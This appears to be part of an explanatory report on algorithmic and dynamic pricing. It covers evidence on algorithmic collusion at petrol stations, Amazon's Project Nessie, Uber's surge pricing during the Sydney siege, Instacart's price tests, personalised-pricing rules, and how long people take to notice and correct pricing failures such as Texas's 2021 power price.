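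The delay before margins rose is the better evidence, because software that followed a fixed rule from installation should have raised them sooner. But the delay is hard to reconcile with the kind of learning seen in the laboratory. *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?* reports that German stations changed their prices more than 20 times a day before a reform in 2026. At 20 changes a day, a program gets about 7,300 prices a year to learn from, less than 1% of the 850,000 periods that Calvano's Q-learners typically needed. Commercial programs start with past data, as Clark and Ershov note, and may use better methods. The delay could also come from a slower human process, such as managers gradually giving the software more freedom.

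A simple rule that immediately matches a rival's price cuts can keep prices high without any learning. In the two-seller market, where both sellers charge 6 and earn 36, a seller that cuts its price to 5 earns 40 if the rival does not react. If the rival matches the cut at once, the seller earns 35, so it has no reason to cut. Brown and MacKay make this point about the German results, which they think could come either from collusion or from both stations committing to fast responses.

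The stations may also have been using the same product. Harrington (2024) notes that software from one vendor, a2i Systems, was widely used in Germany, but Assad and colleagues could not observe which program each station had bought. If neighbouring stations shared a vendor, that may explain some of the increase and make it more like the RealPage cases, even if the vendor never passed private data between the stations. Clark and Ershov accept that whether stations shared a vendor matters for policy, and say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any software firm or petrol brand.

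*Pricing Algorithms* (Friberg, 2025) uses records of which Swedish stations used which algorithm and when. Only a handful used AI. Their prices changed much more often after they adopted it, but their margins were somewhat lower on average, with relatively higher prices during the afternoon peak. This is consistent with the German study, in which a lone adopter gained nothing, and it shows that AI pricing need not raise margins. Simple rules were much more common than AI in Sweden, and in areas with two competing stations, algorithms responded to price cuts faster than people did.

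Restricting how petrol stations change their prices may not help drivers. In April 2026 Germany tried to help them by limiting price increases to once a day, at noon, but a study by the research institute ZEW Mannheim and the Düsseldorf Institute for Competition Economics (DICE) found that petrol margins then rose by about six cents a litre. The study covered only two weeks on either side of the change, so the effect may not last.

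### Higher prices from speed alone

Prices can rise even without learning algorithms or collusion. Brown and MacKay tracked the five largest online sellers of allergy medicines. Two could change prices within an hour, one changed them daily, and two changed them weekly, early on Sunday morning. Compared with the fastest retailer, the daily one charged about 10% more for the same products and the weekly ones about 30% more.

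A slow seller has a reason to charge more if it knows that a fast one will react. Suppose the first seller in the two-seller market can change its price only once a week, while the second always responds immediately with its best reply, p₂ = 3 + p₁/4. The first seller can work out that its sales will be

12 − 2p₁ + (3 + p₁/4) = 15 − 1.75p₁

and its profit is highest at a price of about 4.29. The second seller then charges about 4.07. Both prices are above the competitive price of 4, and both sellers earn more than the 32 they would earn there. The fast seller has the lower price and the higher profit, about 33.2 against 32.1.

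Brown and MacKay fitted a fuller model of this kind to their data and estimated that differences in pricing technology had raised average prices by 5% and profits by 10%, and had made buyers 4% worse off. The price gaps between retailers were observed, but the 5% comes from a simulation, which compares actual prices with those the same firms would charge if they all set prices at the same time. Some of the gaps could also be due to customers willing to pay more at a familiar shop.

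MacKay has since done theoretical work on what he calls "algorithmic coercion". He told WTOP in *What's 'algorithmic coercion,' and why is it making things we buy more* (2026) that some advanced algorithms could leave buyers worse off than an outright cartel would. He named online shops and petrol stations as possible examples, but the research did not examine which companies use such algorithms.

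### Amazon's Project Nessie

In a lawsuit filed in 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleges that Amazon used a secret algorithm, code-named Project Nessie, to identify products for which it expected other online shops to follow its price increases. The agency claims that Amazon used the algorithm to extract more than a billion dollars, according to Marianas Variety's *US judge sets October 2026 trial for FTC antitrust suit against Amazon*.

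The scheme would work against any rival whose software matches Amazon's price. In the two-seller market, a seller whose rival always matches it earns the most by charging the joint-profit price of 6. The rival does not have to agree to the scheme or know about it. If the allegation is true, though, people at Amazon designed the algorithm to find products on which rivals would match its price, so Nessie would not be a case of programs arriving at high prices on their own.

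Amazon said in 2023 that the FTC had mischaracterised Project Nessie. The company said the project was meant to stop its price matching from pushing some prices unsustainably low, and that it had dropped Nessie years earlier because it did not work as intended. In court, Amazon argued that the agency had mistaken "common retail practices" for anticompetitive conduct.

The judge has already rejected some claims in the case, finding that a project that matches rivals' price increases is not "unconscionable" and that concealing it was not deceptive, according to Law360. The trial was due to start in February 2027 but has been moved to 29 March, according to MLex's *US FTC-Amazon antitrust trial pushed back to March 2027*.

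### AI pricing and markups across the economy

In *The rise of AI pricing*, Adams, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied firms across industries. They found 24,461 American job advertisements from 2010 to early 2024 that both required AI skills and mentioned pricing, and linked them to the accounts of listed companies. Firms that recruited for AI pricing had faster growth in sales, employment and markups (the ratio of price to cost).

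The link between AI pricing and markups is small. According to the Kansas City Fed bulletin by three of the researchers, if AI jobs make up one percentage point more of a firm's pricing jobs, its markup grows by an extra 0.3% in total over the period. Larger and more productive firms were more likely to adopt AI pricing, and they might have raised their markups anyway.

Adams and colleagues explain the pattern with a model of a firm that has no competitors and uses AI to learn what customers will pay. A firm that knows this better can charge more even if competition does not weaken. Their measure can also miss landlords and petrol stations that buy ready-made software, because they have no need to hire AI specialists.

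### The missing test of independent learning

According to Lee, the evidence that algorithmic pricing raises prices in practice is "now substantial". That is fair if the evidence includes cases of price-matching rules, fast repricing and resets that sellers chose because they raise prices. No field study has yet shown that separately owned programs from different vendors learned to keep prices high by punishing price cuts.

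Researchers would need to know what software each competitor was running and whether it had learned its responses or followed rules that someone wrote. The German study lacks this information. Friberg knew which algorithms the Swedish stations used, but too few stations used AI to show what happens when AI programs compete with each other. Musolff had a repricing company's own records, but the rules in them came from the company's menus and were not learned.

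A competition authority could get much of the evidence the researchers lacked. Clark and Ershov propose a census of the software that petrol stations use, which would at least show whether neighbouring stations had bought the same product. They also suggest tests in simulated markets, much like Calvano's forced price cut. An authority could run such a test on both the current program and the version first installed to see whether the program had learned to punish price cuts or had done so from the start.

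## Costs the objective leaves out: public anger at dynamic and personalised prices

Automated prices can anger buyers in ways that margins and markups do not capture, as when a seller seems to profit from an emergency or when buyers learn that another shopper paid less for the same eggs. A system built to maximise revenue, or to balance supply and demand, puts no weight on fairness, emergencies or trust unless someone adds a term or a limit for them.

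These costs are easy to leave out because they show up late. Suppose a hardware shop has 30 snow shovels, and after a storm its software raises the price from $15 to $20 and sells them all, bringing in an extra $150 that day. If four regular customers, each worth $40 in future profit, take offence and never come back, the shop ends up $10 worse off. The extra $150 is in the sales data by evening, but the $160 loss is spread over purchases that never happen, and nothing in the data connects it to the shovels.

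### What people count as a fair increase

In telephone surveys for *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking* (1986), Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler asked members of the public about a hardware store that raises the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 the morning after a large snowstorm. In the results reproduced by the textbook publisher McGraw Hill, 82% called this unfair and 18% acceptable. Asked about a store that finds one last copy of a sold-out doll a week before Christmas and auctions it, 74% thought this unfair.

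The respondents thought it acceptable for a firm to raise prices when its profits were under threat, and even to keep prices the same when its costs fell, but they thought it unfair to exploit a shift in demand. They might therefore have accepted the same $5 increase if the wholesaler had started charging more for shovels. Profit-maximising software does not make this distinction, because higher costs and higher demand are both reasons to raise the price.

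Someone who calls $20 unfair in a survey like these may still buy the shovel. But Kahneman and colleagues argue that firms take such opinions into account, and that this helps explain why some prices stay lower than simple theory predicts.

### Uber in the Sydney siege

On Monday 15 December 2014, a gunman took hostages in a café in Sydney's central business district. Many people hurrying to leave the area opened the app of the ride company Uber. Uber's software multiplies the standard fare when riders outnumber available drivers, a practice the company calls surge pricing. Fares reportedly reached four times their level before the siege, according to CNN Money (2014). KQED cited a report that Uber briefly charged at least A$100 (US$82) for a ride out of the district.

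Netimperative (2014) reported that, several hours into the siege, Uber's Sydney office defended the higher fares on Twitter, saying they were meant to bring more drivers to the area. After widespread criticism, it offered free rides instead. In *An Apology*, published on Uber's site eight days after the siege began, Curran (2014) said that in the end nobody paid to leave the district that Monday, and that Uber had refunded all the higher fares from earlier in the day.

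Uber said in its apology that surge pricing "kicks in automatically" and that not stopping it immediately was "the wrong decision". Mumbrella's *Uber apologises over Sydney Siege price surge* reports that the manager of Uber's Australian business also said staff had been too slow to stop it.

The software did what Uber had built it to do, and better information would not have helped. A program that knew about the siege but aimed only to match riders with cars would have set the same multiplier, because cars were scarce whatever the reason. That leaves the objective as the explanation, though it is less clear that it was misspecified for Uber, whose own staff defended the fares for a time. Uber then gave up the money and apologised, which suggests that it did not want the result, although by then the criticism had made keeping the high fares harmful to the company.

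Uber already knew about the problem. In July 2014, five months before the siege, it had agreed with New York's attorney general to cap surge prices during emergencies, and it said it would do the same across the United States. It had no such cap in Sydney, and said in its apology that it was working on a global policy.

Under a global policy, a person or system still has to recognise an emergency. After the attack at London Bridge in June 2017, one rider complained of a 2.1 surge multiplier. Uber replied that it had suspended surge pricing once it heard about the attack, according to Fortune (2017).

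### A New Year's Eve without surge pricing

Uber defends surge pricing by arguing that it gets more people home. Drivers choose their own hours, so a higher fare can bring more of them onto the road. It also leads riders who can travel another way to do so, which frees cars for people who need them more.

The best-known evidence comes from *The Effects of Uber's Surge Pricing*, by Hall, Kendrick and Nosko, which compares two busy nights in New York. After a sold-out concert at Madison Square Garden in March 2015, up to four times as many people as usual opened the app nearby. The surge multiplier varied between 1 and 1.8 for more than an hour. The number of drivers in the area as much as doubled, riders waited 2.6 minutes on average, and the share of requests that ended in a ride did not fall.

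On the other night, 1 January 2015, a technical fault switched off surge pricing across the city for 26 minutes, starting at 1.24 am, and the multiplier dropped from 2.7 to 1. Riders soon took all the free cars, waiting times jumped, and far fewer requests ended in a ride.

Three accounts of the fault agree that service got much worse, but they differ on how many requests went unfilled. According to Uber's summary of the study, the unfilled share rose to 25% and waits rose to eight minutes. The study itself says that most people "were left without a ride", and Business Insider read its chart as showing that drivers filled less than 20% of requests. Business Insider put the start of the fault almost an hour too early, so its reading deserves some caution.

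Two of the three researchers worked for Uber, Hall as its head of economic research and Kendrick as a data scientist. Nosko, of the University of Chicago, received no payment but relied on Uber's internal data and help from its staff. The researchers acknowledge some of the study's limits. They do not claim that surge pricing caused the increase in drivers after the concert, since drivers might have come anyway once they knew a crowd was leaving. On New Year's Eve, the fault that stopped surge pricing also stopped data collection on drivers, so the study can't show how many stayed away or went home.

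### What the share of filled requests leaves out

The share of requests filled can make surge pricing look better than it is. Suppose that on an ordinary evening, with a fare multiplier of *m*, an area has

100 − 20*m* requests an hour, and enough drivers for 60 + 20*m* rides

At the standard fare, *m* = 1, there are 80 requests and 80 rides. Then a crowd arrives and requests rise to 200 − 20*m*. Requests equal rides when 200 − 20*m* = 60 + 20*m*, which gives a multiplier of 3.5. At that fare, all 130 people who request a ride get one. At the standard fare, 180 people would have requested a ride and only 80 (44%) would have got one.

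Surge pricing would have added rides for only 50 of the 100 people left waiting at the standard fare. The other 50 would have seen the higher price and given up, and people who give up do not count as unfilled requests.

Now suppose that no extra drivers come, because police have closed the roads or the area is dangerous. There are 80 rides whatever the fare, so the multiplier has to rise to 6 to bring requests down to 80. Drivers again fill 100% of requests with surge pricing and 44% without it, but surge pricing adds no rides. When fewer drivers respond to higher fares, the multiplier rises further and adds fewer rides.

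The defence therefore depends on drivers responding to higher prices, and there is some evidence that they do. *Surge Pricing Moves Uber's Driver-Partners*, which Uber published on its website, used a fault that hid the surge-price map from some drivers in ten cities. Seeing the map explained 10% to 60% of drivers' decisions about where to position themselves and drew them towards areas with higher prices. Some of those drivers would have been working elsewhere, so other districts may have been left with fewer drivers. In an academic model by Cachon, Daniels and Lobel, described in Olin Business School's *Research finds Uber's surge pricing benefits customers and drivers* (2017), riders can gain from surge pricing when ordinary taxis cannot meet demand at busy times.

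None of this evidence comes from a siege. Cars are also scarce on New Year's Eve, but people who want to leave a party can wait or walk, and drivers have no reason to fear the destination. The study also measures outcomes by total surplus, the combined gains of riders and drivers in money. By that measure, a ride should go to whoever will pay most for it. In an evacuation, the person who pays four times the fare may simply be richer than the person who doesn't, which is much of what the critics in Sydney objected to. The study gives good reason to think that abolishing surge pricing would leave more people stranded on ordinary busy nights. It can't settle whether Uber should have charged four times the fare during the siege, because total surplus, like the software's objective, leaves out the harm those critics objected to.

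A cap has a drawback too, because it can reduce the number of rides. In the example where drivers respond, capping the multiplier at 2 leads to 160 requests but only 100 rides, which is 30 fewer rides than without the cap. A company can avoid this loss by charging riders less, paying drivers the higher rate and covering the difference itself. That would be expensive every Saturday night but affordable in rare emergencies.

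### Drivers who switched off their apps

Drivers can also raise the multiplier on purpose. In May 2019 the Washington television station WJLA reported that Uber and Lyft drivers waiting at Reagan National Airport would switch off their apps together for a minute or two. The software registered a shortage of cars and raised the fare, and the drivers logged back in to collect it. They told the station they did this because the companies paid them too little.

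In the ordinary-evening example, if drivers who could provide 20 rides an hour log off, the area has 40 + 20*m* rides instead of 60 + 20*m*, and the balancing multiplier rises from 1 to 1.5. Riders then pay 50% more during a shortage that ends as soon as the fare goes up. This is possible because the system uses the number of drivers logged in as a proxy for the number nearby, and drivers control whether they are logged in. One report from one airport doesn't show how common this was, but any system that pays people more when they seem scarce gives them a reason to fake a shortage.

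### Instacart's price tests

With surge pricing, every rider in an area can see that fares have gone up, but shoppers on the American grocery platform Instacart had no way of knowing that others were seeing different prices. In 2022 Instacart bought Eversight, whose software runs price experiments for shops and food brands. Instacart told retailers on its website that shoppers "are not aware that they're in an experiment" and that the price changes were negligible for any one shopper.

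Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) describes how the think tank worked with the consumer group Consumer Reports and the media organisation More Perfect Union to expose the tests. The three organisations ran five sessions in September 2025, four by video call and one in a conference room. In each session, volunteers opened Instacart at the same time, chose the same shop, added the same 18 to 20 items to their baskets and took screenshots of the prices. Where possible, they chose collection so that delivery would not affect the comparison. The sessions covered three Safeway and two Target stores. Of the 437 people who took part, 193 submitted complete and correct data.

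About 74% of the items had more than one price. For those items, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23%. A dozen eggs at a Safeway in Washington, D.C., had five prices between $3.99 and $4.79. The gap between whole baskets was smaller, about 7% on average, because a shopper shown a high price for one item could be shown a low price for another. At a Safeway in Seattle, the same basket cost $114.34, $119.85 or $123.93.

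Groundwork Collaborative calculated that the 7% would come to about $1,200 a year for a household of four. That figure compares a family that always sees the highest prices with one that always sees the lowest. If Instacart assigned shoppers to prices at random and reshuffled them between tests, as short-term experiments might, most families' extra cost would be well below $1,200.

Instacart said that it assigned shoppers at random and used no personal or demographic data in its price tests. The investigators' results are consistent with this, as they compared prices by age, race, gender, income and use of Instacart and found only small differences that could easily be due to chance. However, the study had 193 volunteers who were not typical of the population, so it could have missed a modest effect. Instacart also said that food brands advertising on its platform might use data on shoppers'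 behaviour to target discounts.

Some of the differences did not affect what people paid. All shoppers at one Safeway saw ketchup on sale at $4.99, but the crossed-out "original" price was $5.29 for some and as much as $5.59 for others, so the discount looked bigger to some of them.

The investigators published their findings on 9 December 2025. Over the next two weeks, at least twelve members of Congress wrote to Instacart or the FTC. On 22 December, Instacart ended the price tests, saying they had "missed the mark for some customers", according to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*. Instacart still lets retailers and brands test different promotions and discounts. Its $60 million settlement with the FTC that month concerned delivery charges and subscriptions, not the price tests.

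Instacart could not have predicted this reaction from its tests, which measured how people respond to a higher price when they don't know that others are paying less. If a shopper finds eggs too expensive at $4.79 and doesn't buy them, the software can use that to estimate demand. But until a newspaper reports the experiment, a shopper who would leave Instacart over it looks the same in the data as one who would stay. More data from the same tests would have made the demand estimates more precise, but would still have counted the loss of these shoppers as zero.

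Random price tests have a legitimate purpose. The Associated Press's *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025) compares them to shops charging different prices in different locations to learn what customers will pay. Such tests also help sellers avoid misjudging demand, as the sellers simulated by Baek and colleagues did. Sellers can get the same protection by changing a price for everyone at random times, or by comparing whole shops. These methods are slower and less precise, because the weather or a local event can also change sales, but no two people in the same shop see different prices at the same time.

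### Anger without an algorithm

Outrage over a price does not prove that an algorithm set it. In February 2024 Kirk Tanner, chief executive of the burger chain Wendy's, told investors that the company would test dynamic pricing on digital menu boards from as early as 2025. News reports compared this to Uber's surge pricing, and customers were angry at the prospect of paying more for burgers at lunchtime, although the system had not charged anyone. Within two weeks, Wendy's said that it had no plans to raise prices at busy times and that the new menu boards could be used to offer discounts at quiet ones.

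The 2024 sale of tickets for the British band Oasis disappointed many fans. The shows were first advertised at £148.50, but some fans who reached the front of the online queue after hours of waiting had minutes to decide whether to pay more than £350, according to News Sniffer's *Ticketmaster forced to change how it advertises tickets after Oasis row*. Many wrongly blamed software that raised prices as demand grew.

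The Competition and Markets Authority investigated the seller, Ticketmaster, and found no evidence of this. Its chief executive described two other problems in a letter to a parliamentary committee (Cardell, 2025). Ticketmaster had sold standing tickets at two prices, moving to the higher one when the cheaper tickets ran out, and had not told the people in the queue. It had also sold "platinum" tickets for almost two and a half times the standard price without properly explaining that some of them offered nothing extra.

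A person could have run both schemes with a printed price list, so better software would not have solved the problem. The remedies were about information. Ticketmaster agreed to tell fans 24 hours ahead when a sale would have tiered prices, to show the range of prices when they joined the queue, and to stop using misleading labels. The regulator did not find evidence of real-time pricing, but it had concerns about how Ticketmaster treated fans, which it settled by agreement without going to court. Ticketmaster therefore overstated the result when it welcomed what it called confirmation of "no dynamic pricing, no unfair practices", as quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *Ticketmaster didn’t use dynamic pricing for Oasis concerts*.

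Durbin and D'Innocenzio report that Walmart's electronic shelf labels do not scan shoppers' faces or phones to set individual prices, despite social media posts suggesting that they do. They also cite researchers who tracked an unnamed grocery chain and found "virtually no surge pricing" after it installed such labels.

Anger is still useful evidence about what people want from a pricing system. Wendy's learned that customers would resent higher prices at busy times before it had charged any, which did far less harm than finding out by charging them, as Uber did. But to learn what a system did, someone has to examine its prices or software, as the Instacart investigators and the British regulator did.

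### Who gains from personalised prices

Personalised pricing attracts the strongest suspicion, though it doesn't always hurt buyers. It does hurt them when a seller has no costs and two customers, one willing to pay $10 and the other $6. If the seller must charge both the same price, it earns the most at $6, and the first customer pays $4 less than they were willing to. If it knows exactly what each will pay, it charges $10 and $6, and neither customer saves anything.

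Now suppose the second customer will pay only $4. With a single price, the seller earns most by charging $10, and the second customer doesn't buy. If the seller can personalise prices but underestimates what each customer will pay by $1, it charges $9 and $3. It then earns $12 instead of $10, and both customers are $1 better off than with a single price.

The FTC's *Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026) draws much the same conclusions from the limited research. Personalised prices probably raise profits, they help some consumers and hurt others, and consumers are less likely to benefit as the methods become more sophisticated. One study it cites found that consumers can be worse off when only some competing firms can personalise prices than when all or none can. The FTC also says that the extent of personalised pricing is not well known. A staff report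 from January 2025 found that companies selling tools that can tailor prices and promotions had at least 250 clients, but those clients may not all use the tools to set individual prices.

### Rules on personalised prices in late 2026

Durbin and D'Innocenzio report that legislators in at least 30 American states considered pricing bills in 2026, including bills on algorithmic and personalised prices. Maryland, New Jersey and Connecticut recently restricted the use of shoppers' personal data to set their prices. The Maryland and New Jersey laws concentrate on groceries and exempt some loyalty discounts and promotions, while Connecticut's covers more of retail.

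Since November 2025, New York has required most companies that use personal data to set prices to display the notice "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". Groundwork Collaborative doubts that this helps shoppers much, because companies need not disclose which data they used or whether the data raised or lowered the price. Companies may also fail to display the notice properly. In January 2026, the state's attorney general complained that shoppers could reach Instacart's disclosures only through fine print.

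The FTC's proposal, announced on 19 August 2026, would ask for more detail. Where shoppers reasonably expect everyone to see the same price, a firm that personalises it should say so clearly and disclose the basis and the types of data it used. The agency says that omitting this information would probably break the existing law against unfair or deceptive practices. For example, a shopper might mistake a higher price based on their estimated income for a loyalty discount.

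The FTC's commissioners approved the proposed policy statement on personalised pricing by two votes to none and took comments until 25 September, according to DLA Piper's *FTC seeks comment on proposed enforcement policy statement regarding personalized pricing* (2026). The FTC says Congress has not given it the power to ban the practice outright. Critics want it to do more than require disclosure. Center for American Progress' *5 Ways the FTC Can Protect Americans From AI-Fueled Surveillance Pricing* (2026) argues for limits on harmful uses of personal data and more consumer control over how firms use that data.

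Rules about personal data would not cover much of what made people angry at Uber and Instacart. Uber's multiplier in Sydney depended on how many people wanted a car, and in its proposal the FTC explicitly accepts that ride prices vary with local supply and demand. If Instacart's tests were random, as the company says, they did not use personal data. To cover those tests, a law would have to forbid showing different shoppers different prices at the same time, whatever the reason.

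Retailers mostly deny personalising prices. Walmart's chief executive, John Furner, wrote in September 2026 that "We price the product, not the person", and said that its digital labels do not raise prices according to the weather, the time of day or the shopper. A California lawsuit alleged that Target's app showed lower prices before shoppers entered a store and raised them once they were inside. Target agreed to pay $5 million and to stop using location technology to increase prices, but said the app had only shown accurate prices for each store and sales channel.

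Outsiders can check such statements by comparing screenshots, as the Instacart volunteers did, but they cannot tell from a price gap alone what caused it. In July 2026 Consumer Reports (2026) told the FTC that its investigation had found Uber and Lyft offering riders markedly different prices, and sent a petition with 32,330 signatures. On 28 October the FTC (2026) ordered nine large airlines, ride companies and food-delivery firms to provide detailed information for a study of personalised pricing. Unlike the volunteers, the FTC can demand to see which data a company used to set a price.

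## How long people take to notice and stop a pricing failure

Instacart's price tests went on until outside investigators compared screenshots and published their findings. The oversight lag is the time from the start of a failure until people stop it. In that time, someone has to notice that a price is wrong, someone has to find the cause, and someone with the authority to stop the failure has to act. Undoing the harm is a fourth step, which usually comes after the failure has stopped and gets harder the longer the first three take.

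Any of the four can be the slow one. In the penny sales of 2014, people noticed almost at once, but sellers could not recall goods that Amazon had already shipped. At the airline with 25-year-old pricing code, revenue managers knew that many fares were too low but had no power to change them. According to the shareholders' complaint, Zillow's pricing analysts could see the automatic additions made under Project Ketchup but could not remove them.

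The table compares eight incidents. Several of the times are estimates, and RealPage and its clients deny wrongdoing.

| Incident | Time until someone noticed | Who noticed | What people could reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penny sales on Amazon | Under an hour | Shoppers and a competitor | Most orders, but not shipped goods |
| Uber fares in the Sydney siege | Hours | Riders and the public | All the higher fares |
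| The $23.7 million book | About six weeks | A customer | Everything, as probably nobody paid |
| Zillow's offers for homes | Up to five months | Zillow's staff | Very little, as Zillow owned the homes |
| Instacart's price tests | Up to three years | Outside investigators | Future prices only |
| Margins at German petrol stations | About three years | Researchers | Nothing |
| British poster cartel | About four years | A cartel member, who told the regulator | Future prices only |
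| Rents set with RealPage | At least four years | Renters | Part of the alleged overcharge, through settlements |

Absurd prices lasted for hours or weeks, and plausible prices that were too high lasted for years. But the table has only eight cases, all of which became public. A plausible price that is still wrong today can't appear in it, so the real lag for such prices is probably longer than the table shows. Some absurd prices must also be missing. Eisen thought it impossible that his laboratory had stumbled on the only upward price spiral on Amazon.

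The short and long rows also differ in who lost money. The penny sales hurt the operators, who wanted them to stop, whereas high rents and petrol margins benefit the firms that charge them. Two other cases help to separate the effect of who lost money from the effect of how odd the price looked, because in both the operator lost money on prices that looked unremarkable. Zillow overpaid for homes by 5% to 7% and found out within months because it had to resell them, which gave it an independent check on each price. The airline that set its fares too low had no such check, and its code stayed in use for decades. A modest error can therefore last for years even when the operator bears the loss, but it is likely to end sooner if whoever bears the loss soon sees a figure to compare the price with.

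Operators were seldom the first to notice a pricing failure. The Guardian reported that one seller learned of the penny sales when a competitor phoned to ask whether he knew that all his listings were priced at a penny.

### What a delay costs

When a failure does the same harm every day, the total loss is the daily harm multiplied by the number of days it lasts. For example, one shop sells 100 games a day at £10, which is the right price. A fault cuts the price to 1p for an hour, and people order 5,000 copies, so the shop loses £9.99 × 5,000 = £49,950. In a second shop with the same sales, the software charges £10.50 and nobody notices for three years. Its buyers overpay by 50p × 100 × 1,095 days = £54,750. The second failure costs more, although no customer would have thought 50p worth complaining about.

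If Calder-Wang and Kim's estimate of the overcharge is right, each month of delay in stopping it cost tenants whose rents were set with RealPage's software about $105 million in total.

In a feedback loop the error itself grows. The book's price rose by a factor of 1.2684 in each round, so a ceiling set at *k* times the starting price stops it after

ln *k* / ln 1.2684 rounds

For a ceiling of ten times the starting price, this gives 9.7, so the price passes the ceiling in the tenth round. For a ceiling of a hundred times, it gives 19.4, so the price passes it in the twentieth. A seller who sets the ceiling ten times too high therefore stops the spiral only ten rounds later. If the spiral had begun at $134.97, even the higher ceiling would have stopped it at about $13,500, a month before the peak.

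Such a ceiling doesn't catch a price that is 5% too high, because 1.05 times the right price is well below ten times, or even one and a half times. A ceiling tight enough to catch it would also catch many correct prices, because the right price varies. Suppose the right price is normally distributed from week to week, with a mean of £100 and a standard deviation of £10, and the seller sets a ceiling of £105. Software that always charged the right price would hit the ceiling in 31% of weeks, and software that always charged 5% too much would hit it in 50%. A seller could tell those rates apart over a year or two, but only if they knew that 31% was normal. To know that, they would need to know how the right price varies, which is what they bought the software to work out.

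### When a manager can override the software

Another safeguard is to have software recommend prices and let a person decide. *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations* (Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner, 2023) studies this arrangement at nine family-run hotels, eight of them in resorts, with around 50 rooms each. The hotels buy recommendations from a European company, which supplied the data. The data cover about 14 months at each hotel and contain almost six million daily records of the recommended and actual price for a given room and arrival date, along with about 60,000 bookings. A manager can accept recommendations with a single click but has to open another screen to type in a different price.

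Managers changed the price for a given room and date about once every 35 days, while the recommendation changed about once every seven days. When the old price had matched the old recommendation, managers who changed the price copied the new recommendation exactly in 84% of cases, and in 95% of cases if the recommendation had moved by at least 10%. Across all the records, the shares were about 67% and 86%.

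Managers were thus most likely to copy the largest changes, which most need checking. Garcia and colleagues explain this by managers' limited time. Busy managers ignore small changes, and when a change is large enough to deserve their attention, they click "accept" to save time. The study doesn't include a known pricing failure, so it can't show whether the same managers would have approved a room priced at 1p.

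When managers typed in their own price, they moved it by only 0.72% on average for each 1% change in the recommendation. Garcia and colleagues conclude that the recommendations were exaggerated and that managers expected this. The software company and the manager both want the hotel to earn more, but only the manager has to spend time changing a price. The company therefore gains by overstating a change, because a manager is more likely to act on a bigger one. They estimate that recommendations overstated changes by about 20%, so if the software calculated that a 5% rise was justified, it would recommend 6%. A manager who copied that recommendation would charge slightly too much.

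Garcia and colleagues also estimated what would happen if the software set prices by itself. Compared with never changing prices, managers who received recommendations reduced the loss from wrong prices by 1% to 3%, and the software alone would have reduced it by 4% to 36%, depending on the hotel. About 80% of that gain would have come from changing prices more often. The managers had access to better information than the software but rarely took the time to use it. In the estimates for all nine hotels together, that information accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in the best price.

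These gains come from a model, not a trial, and the model assumes that the software's objective is to maximize the hotel's earnings. It therefore provides little evidence about a system with a bad objective, where faster changes would put bad prices in front of customers sooner. A manager who looks at a price every 35 days is slower both to introduce a mistake and to correct it.

### The Texas power price of February 2021

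In Texas, a price that people set by hand in an emergency stayed in place after the blackouts had ended. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the state's power grid and its wholesale market, in which a formula raises the price of electricity as spare capacity shrinks, up to a maximum that was then $9,000 a megawatt-hour. On 15 February 2021, with almost half the state's generating equipment frozen in a winter storm, ERCOT ordered blackouts. The price should have risen to the maximum, but at times it fell as low as $1,200. ERCOT believed that holding some power in reserve to keep the grid stable had caused the formula to set prices as if the blackouts were over, according to the Supreme Court of Texas's opinion in *Public Utility Commission of Texas v. Luminant Energy Company LLC* (2024).

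People fixed that failure quickly. The Public Utility Commission, which oversees ERCOT, met the same evening and ordered it to make prices reflect the blackouts. ERCOT then manually entered a value that raised the price to $9,000.

ERCOT withdrew its last blackout instructions at 11:55 pm on 17 February, but it kept the price at $9,000 until 9 am on the 19th. Potomac Economics, the market's independent monitor, wrote to the commission on 4 March that the high price should have ended with the blackouts, and that the extra 32 hours had added $16 billion in costs. It recommended correcting the prices, but the commission refused the next day. The commission's chairman, Arthur D'Andrea, said that companies had made decisions based on those prices and that it was "nearly impossible to unscramble this sort of egg" (Watson, 2021). Futures contracts tied to the prices were due to settle that afternoon.

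Buyers could have recovered less than the $16 billion, because many of them owned power stations or had fixed their prices in advance. In a second letter, Potomac Economics (2021) estimated that its proposed corrections would move $5.1 billion between companies. This included about $3.2 billion for energy, $1 billion for payments to generators for power that nobody needed, and $0.9 billion from a separate error in the price of reserves. The first two sums total $4.2 billion, or about $130 million for each hour of delay. Potomac also acknowledged that many futures contracts had by then settled at the inflated prices, which complicated a correction.

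D'Andrea told legislators that the monitor had since given a lower figure, $3.2 billion. Carrie Bivens, who led the monitoring team, replied in an email to Utility Dive (2021) that the $16 billion figure stood. Bivens was right that the figures measure different things. The $16 billion is how far the market was overpriced, and the $3.2 billion is part of the money that would change hands in a correction.

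A deeper disagreement was over whether anyone had made a mistake. ERCOT and the commission said they had kept the price high on purpose, so that power stations would stay on and large industrial users would stay off through two more morning peaks. According to a later report by Watson (2021), Bivens answered that ERCOT had plenty of reserves for most of that time. If ERCOT's account is correct, the price stayed high because the people in charge chose to keep it there, not because they were slow to notice it.

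The Texas Senate voted 27 to 3 to reprice the 32 hours, but the bill stalled in the House, and the prices became final on 20 March, according to BloombergNEF (2021). Luminant, a power company that says it lost a net $1 billion buying electricity at $9,000 during the storm, challenged the commission's orders in court. An appeals court struck them down in 2023, but the Supreme Court of Texas upheld them in June 2024. It ruled on the commission's power to make the orders, not on whether ERCOT had kept the price up for too long. The judges did not accept that the bills could no longer be changed, since ERCOT's rules allow it to recalculate bills across the whole market and ERCOT had done so shortly before the storm. But the authorities don't have to reprice, as the law firm Reed Smith notes in its summary.

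The commission's order linked the high price to the blackouts, but the value ERCOT had entered by hand stayed in place until someone removed it. An expiry condition would have helped whether or not the price should have stayed at $9,000 after the blackouts ended, because ERCOT would have had to make a new, recorded decision to keep it there.

### Which guardrails shorten the lag

Price floors and ceilings take little effort to set up and work well against absurd prices, especially when separate software enforces them. Sellers can also set limits on Amazon's own site, and these would work even if a fault had disabled the repricer's floor. Amazon takes a listing down right away when it receives a price outside those limits, according to Repricer.com's *Potential pricing errors*. A false alarm therefore takes the product off sale until the seller corrects the price.

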